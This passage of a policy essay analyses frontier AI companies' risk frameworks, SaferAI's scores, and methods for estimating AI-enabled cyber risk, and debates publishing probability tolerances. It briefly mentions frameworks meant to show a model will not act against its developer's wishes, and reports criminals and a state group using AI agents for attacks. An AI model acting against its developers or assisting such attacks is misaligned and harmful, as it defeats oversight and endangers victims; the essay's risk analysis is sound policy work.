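3. So nobody can estimate the risk yet, and the science is immature.

None of the twelve frameworks SaferAI scored in October 2025 states an accepted probability of severe harm. This shows that companies can't estimate that probability well only if they would state a figure when they could, which is much less certain. A company with excellent estimates might still not disclose how much risk it accepts, because of its lawyers, its rivals or the likely headlines. A company with no estimates could still state a tolerance, since that is a value judgement. Companies probably can't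 estimate the probability well, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who have tried to build models of AI risk, and much less comes from the frameworks.

### Other reasons for silence

Companies might be avoiding probabilities for legal reasons. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create liability, though they think this exposure is part of a framework's purpose. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation. That is a small sum for the biggest developers, who probably have more to fear from a lawsuit after a disaster. In such a lawsuit, a published tolerance would show that the company had foreseen the deaths and accepted the risk.

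The fines cannot explain the original omissions, because lawmakers had only just introduced the bill when most companies published their frameworks in early 2025. Fear of the law should also make companies vague about everything, but some of their promises are specific. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, and G42 commits to an outside audit every year. Critics could hold any of these promises against the company. The promises all concern things the company controls, whereas the probability of a catastrophe depends partly on what people outside the company do.

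Competition gives companies another reason to avoid a fixed limit, which would bind them whatever their rivals did. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent protection, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision for comparing its risk with that of competitors when it decides on a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, defends this flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

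Competition is unlikely to be the whole reason companies don't state a probability. If it were the main reason, companies outside the race for the best model should be freer to state one. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the highest score on 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside this leading group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. By that reasoning, Naver could easily have promised to keep the risk of a mass-casualty attack below one in a million a year, but neither Naver nor any of the other six companies outside the group did so.

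Companies may also be unwilling to say how many deaths they would accept. OpenAI and xAI have both published death tolls, but only to define the disasters they want to prevent. It is much harder for a company to say publicly that it will go ahead despite a stated probability of such a disaster.

Companies in other industries rarely have to state how much risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues list nuclear power, shipping, aviation and space as industries in which regulators mandate or recommend specific limits. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't need to announce what crash rate it would accept, because the regulator has already chosen a number. AI companies may not have given a number only because nobody has chosen one for them.

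The EU's Code of Practice and California's law do not set an acceptable probability either. This is better evidence about the science than the companies' omissions, because the officials who write such rules have no competing product to launch. It is also unusual, since Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely state risk thresholds only in words. Lobbying and political caution could explain the omission, but regulators would also have good reason to leave out a number if they had no way to check compliance with it.

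The thresholds vary partly because the companies differ. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks concerns a moderately skilled attacker, Google DeepMind's and Meta's concern highly skilled ones, and Microsoft's cover both novices and experts. A company that sells mainly to businesses may reasonably worry about different attackers than a company that lets anyone download its models.

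This kind of variety is not a sign of weak science. Aviation regulators count failures per flight hour and nuclear regulators count deaths per plant per year, because planes and reactors differ. But differences between AI products would explain why companies published different probabilities, and they have published none. The same study found that the companies' cyber thresholds increasingly rely on the same few elements. Five companies, for example, treat the discovery or exploitation of zero-day flaws as a warning sign. The companies seem to agree on what to watch for but not on how to measure it, roughly as one would expect in a young field.

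### What the peer ceilings can show

We can use SaferAI's scores to test whether companies lack the methods or the will. Its "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision found at any of the twelve companies. If the ceiling is high and the median score is low, good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. If both are low, nobody has published good practices to copy.

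| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance may come from companies not adopting established practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is also 0%. Even the highest scores are low in risk analysis, which covers risk tolerances and thresholds, and the problem there may instead be that mature methods have yet to be developed.

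The 28% ceiling for risk analysis appears to be a mistake. OpenAI alone scores 28% in this area, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion should score higher, because Meta does better than OpenAI at describing its risk tolerance in words. Applying SaferAI's weights to the best scores gives a ceiling of about 39%, and the same calculation reproduces the other three ceilings to within three points. The gap in risk analysis is therefore about 22 points, twice the published figure. Risk analysis still has the smallest gap and the lowest ceiling, but it no longer looks so different from risk identification.

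The governance gap is also weaker evidence of unwillingness than it looks. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which has the highest score on some governance criteria, though leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by only about six points. A larger problem is that the scores measure what companies wrote down. Microsoft and Amazon score 24% and 22%, and both presumably have many auditors and risk managers for the rest of their business. But they could say in a paragraph that those people also oversee AI risk, so leaving it out is at least partly a choice.

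A low top score is harder to interpret, because a company that cannot do something and a company that refuses to do it both score zero. The individual criteria help a little. The table shows the highest score on some of them and what a higher score would require.

| Criterion | Highest score | What a company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Not interfering with outside testers' findings | 0% | A promise |
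| Consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance | 10% | Meetings |
| Looking for unknown kinds of risk before release | 10% | Staff, and methods that researchers have already tried |
| Numeric limits for safeguards against misuse | 10% | Tests that some companies already run |
| Attaching a probability to its risk tolerance | 10% | A value judgement, and an estimate to apply it |
| Showing that its thresholds keep risk within its tolerance | 25% or 50% (SaferAI gives both) | A risk model |

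Missing science can't be the only obstacle, because the last row would then have the lowest score, and it has the highest. No company needs a scientific breakthrough to let outside testers publish what they find. OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 Beta, promised a dedicated workstream for adding new kinds of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI later dropped the promise, so a lack of ideas can't explain its absence. OpenAI also measured how often GPT-6 Astra refused forbidden hacking requests, and could have published a minimum refusal rate before running the test.

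Other scores do suggest that limits in the science are holding companies back. The ceiling is 74% for securing a model against theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. It falls to 40% for safeguards against misuse and 38% for showing that a model will not cause harm by acting against its developer's wishes. The median for this last subject is only 6%, and companies mostly describe research they hope to do. A general dislike of firm promises would not obviously explain why the ceiling is so much higher for security than for the other two.

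The scores therefore show that the companies' silence is partly a choice, but not how much of it is. They are least informative about the missing probabilities, since a company needs both the will and an estimate to state and apply one. A regulator could learn more by asking each company for its tolerance in confidence. Companies that publish nothing might give a figure in private, which would show that publicity was the obstacle, or they might reply that they had never chosen one, which would be more worrying.

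### Attempts to estimate the risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives more direct evidence about whether anyone can estimate AI risk. It reports no consensus on the best methods, even though the EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" ones. It compares two approaches, both focused on cyberattacks.

Murray and colleagues published the first approach in 2025. They start with a scenario that specifies the attacker, the target and the method. They then estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely the attacker is to complete every step, and how much damage results. They take the figures for a world without AI from historical data. Experts estimate how a model's score on a particular test would change each figure, and give their answers as ranges. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them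 to produce an uncertainty interval for the expected damage each year.

In a companion paper, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of cyberattack. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and used models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They considered four ways in which AI could increase the risk:

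- More people might attack.
- Each attacker might attack more often.
- Each step might succeed more often.
- A successful attack might do more damage.

In the modelling, AI helped with every type of attack, but in different ways. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them work faster or made it easier for beginners to start. This helps in deciding where to put safeguards, but setting a limit on risk also requires knowing the size of the effect. The estimated size depends heavily on what experts think a benchmark score means for a real attack. Some of these "experts" were language models playing the part, which makes it easy to collect many estimates, but estimates from similar models are not independent.

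The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Berkeley, explains how to build one. Each point in the network stands for something uncertain, such as whether malicious code written by an AI reaches expert quality, and arrows show which points influence others. New evidence about one point changes the probabilities at the others.

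The inputs are test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion. The modellers can treat an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of employees would fall for a phishing email written by AI, and the modellers give her opinion the weight of ten observations. If 18 out of 40 employees in a trial then fall for such an email, the combined estimate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. With a weight of 100 observations, the estimate would be only about 27%. The modellers have to choose the weight, and when data are scarce, that choice can affect the estimate more than the data do.

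The Berkeley researchers illustrate their method by turning concerns about phishing into variables that someone could measure and monitor. They deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold. The variables are useful, but they are a long way from a figure for deciding whether a company may release a model.

Bayesian networks also have technical limits. The number of probabilities they need can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, many of which would have to come from experts. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

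Most current risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says is rarely justified. A model with ten such quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Assuming independence can change the result a great deal. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts put the chance that a new AI model can do each one at 50%. Given those same estimates, the chance that the model can do all five is about 3% if the abilities are independent, but 50% if they all depend on a single underlying skill.

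The data are also poor. Many benchmarks are close to saturation, and incident records often leave out whether the attacker used AI. Consulting experts is slow and expensive, and they struggle to give informed answers without some data.

All this makes the models hard to validate. The obvious check is backtesting, or running a model on past years and comparing its output with what happened. Workshop participants pointed out that sources differ widely on how much damage past attacks caused, so a modeller may not know what the output should have been. It is also getting harder to use recent attacks as a baseline for what attackers could do without AI, because they are adopting it for ordinary work. Eventually, researchers may be able to measure uplift only by recruiting volunteers and giving AI to half of them.

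Cyberattacks are the easiest of these risks to model because there are many cases to count. In early 2025, according to the Berkeley study, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Even so, an estimate based on the first case would have been out of date by the time of the second. Modellers have far fewer pathogen attacks to count, and no catastrophic losses of control.

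Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this lack of data by placing each risk in a broad band and recording the assumptions behind it, instead of calculating a precise probability. Their method covers harms from incompetent AI systems as well as capable ones. Using bands seems more honest given the evidence, but if a threshold fell in the middle of a band, it would still be unclear whether the risk exceeded it.

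The field is small, and its members are not neutral about it. Malcolm Murray worked on the scenario method, the workshop paper and SaferAI's ratings, while Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman worked on the Bayesian network study and the workshop paper. They all want more quantitative modelling, so their long list of its weaknesses is fairly convincing. The science looks immature because researchers can describe how a catastrophe might happen and put ranges on the steps, but have great difficulty checking those ranges against real events.

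The ranges are still useful. In the earlier pathogen example, the added risk stayed above the tolerance across a hundredfold range in the number of attempts. The developer can therefore be confident that the model needs safeguards, but does not know whether they must remove half of the added risk or nearly all of it.

### Whether to publish rough numbers now

Some people conclude that companies should publish rough estimates and tolerances now, because even a poor estimate exposes its assumptions to criticism. The workshop paper adds that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it reveals missing evidence and the steps where a safeguard would help most.

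Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. In its 2023 Beta, OpenAI suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. The Berkeley researchers noticed that this figure later disappeared, but they could not find out why.

Supporters of publishing risk estimates often cite nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Supporters say early nuclear estimates were poor but improved because engineers had to show their methods and answer criticism. On this view, AI companies that publish no estimates until they have good ones will wait a long time.

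Others would keep using capability thresholds until the estimates improve. They can reply that a reactor is a poor comparison. Engineers could list a reactor's parts and most of the ways they might fail, and the reactor did not change while they corrected their calculations. A language model can do an open-ended range of things, and a newer model may be released before experts have finished discussing the current one.

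Their main worry is that false precision misleads, because people repeat a number and forget the caveats. If one company puts its added risk at one in 1,000 a year and another says one in 10,000, most readers will think the second company is safer, though its estimate may be lower only because it assumed that the steps of an attack are independent. The incentive to produce low estimates, which Koessler and colleagues warn about, makes such comparisons even less reliable.

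The best reply is that capability thresholds are also falsely precise. A model that scores just below the threshold passes and one that scores just above it fails, though the two may be almost equally dangerous. The threshold also implies a tolerance for risk. Leaving that tolerance unstated protects readers from a misleading number, but it also prevents them from objecting to the tolerance itself.

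Companies can reduce the danger of false precision by publishing ranges. Koessler and colleagues describe semi-quantitative scales with bands such as 1–5% for likelihood or 10,000–100,000 for deaths, which few readers would mistake for careful measurements.

Sceptics can answer that a wide range commits a company to very little. If it tolerates 0.001 attacks a year and estimates that its model will add between 0.0001 and 0.1, it can defend any decision. A tolerance without an estimate commits it to even less. A company could announce that it accepts no more than one catastrophe in a billion years, and nobody could prove that it had broken its word. Visibility is also a limited benefit when companies can remove a published number and carry on, as xAI and Google DeepMind have done.

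These are good objections to publishing only a tolerance and a range. A company can meet most of them by also saying in advance which end of the range will count. If it promises to compare the higher, more cautious end with its tolerance, an estimate of 0.0001 to 0.1 fails, and the company needs better evidence to release its model. This would be too strict as an automatic rule, because a company could almost never rule out a very high figure for a rare event. But a company could be required to explain publicly why it released a model that failed this test, which is more than any of the current wording requires.

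People who prefer to wait until estimates improve should also say how good the estimates need to be. For cyberattacks, some of the evidence is getting worse as AI-free baselines disappear. If companies keep their risk models private in the meantime, outsiders will have little to test or correct.

The two positions are compatible in practice. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but they still encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds. A company can publish an estimate without publicly revealing the details of an attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favours tiered disclosure, under which the public might see the estimate and main assumptions while a regulator sees the individual steps.

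Cyberattacks are the sensible place to start testing forecasts. A company could forecast how often criminals will use its models in serious attacks over the next year, and anyone could then compare the forecast with the incidents that followed. The comparison would be rough because people keep poor records of AI's part in attacks, but it would probably reveal a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 50. There will hopefully never be enough attacks with biological weapons to test a forecast, so those estimates will have to remain wide, and arguments about them will mostly concern their assumptions.
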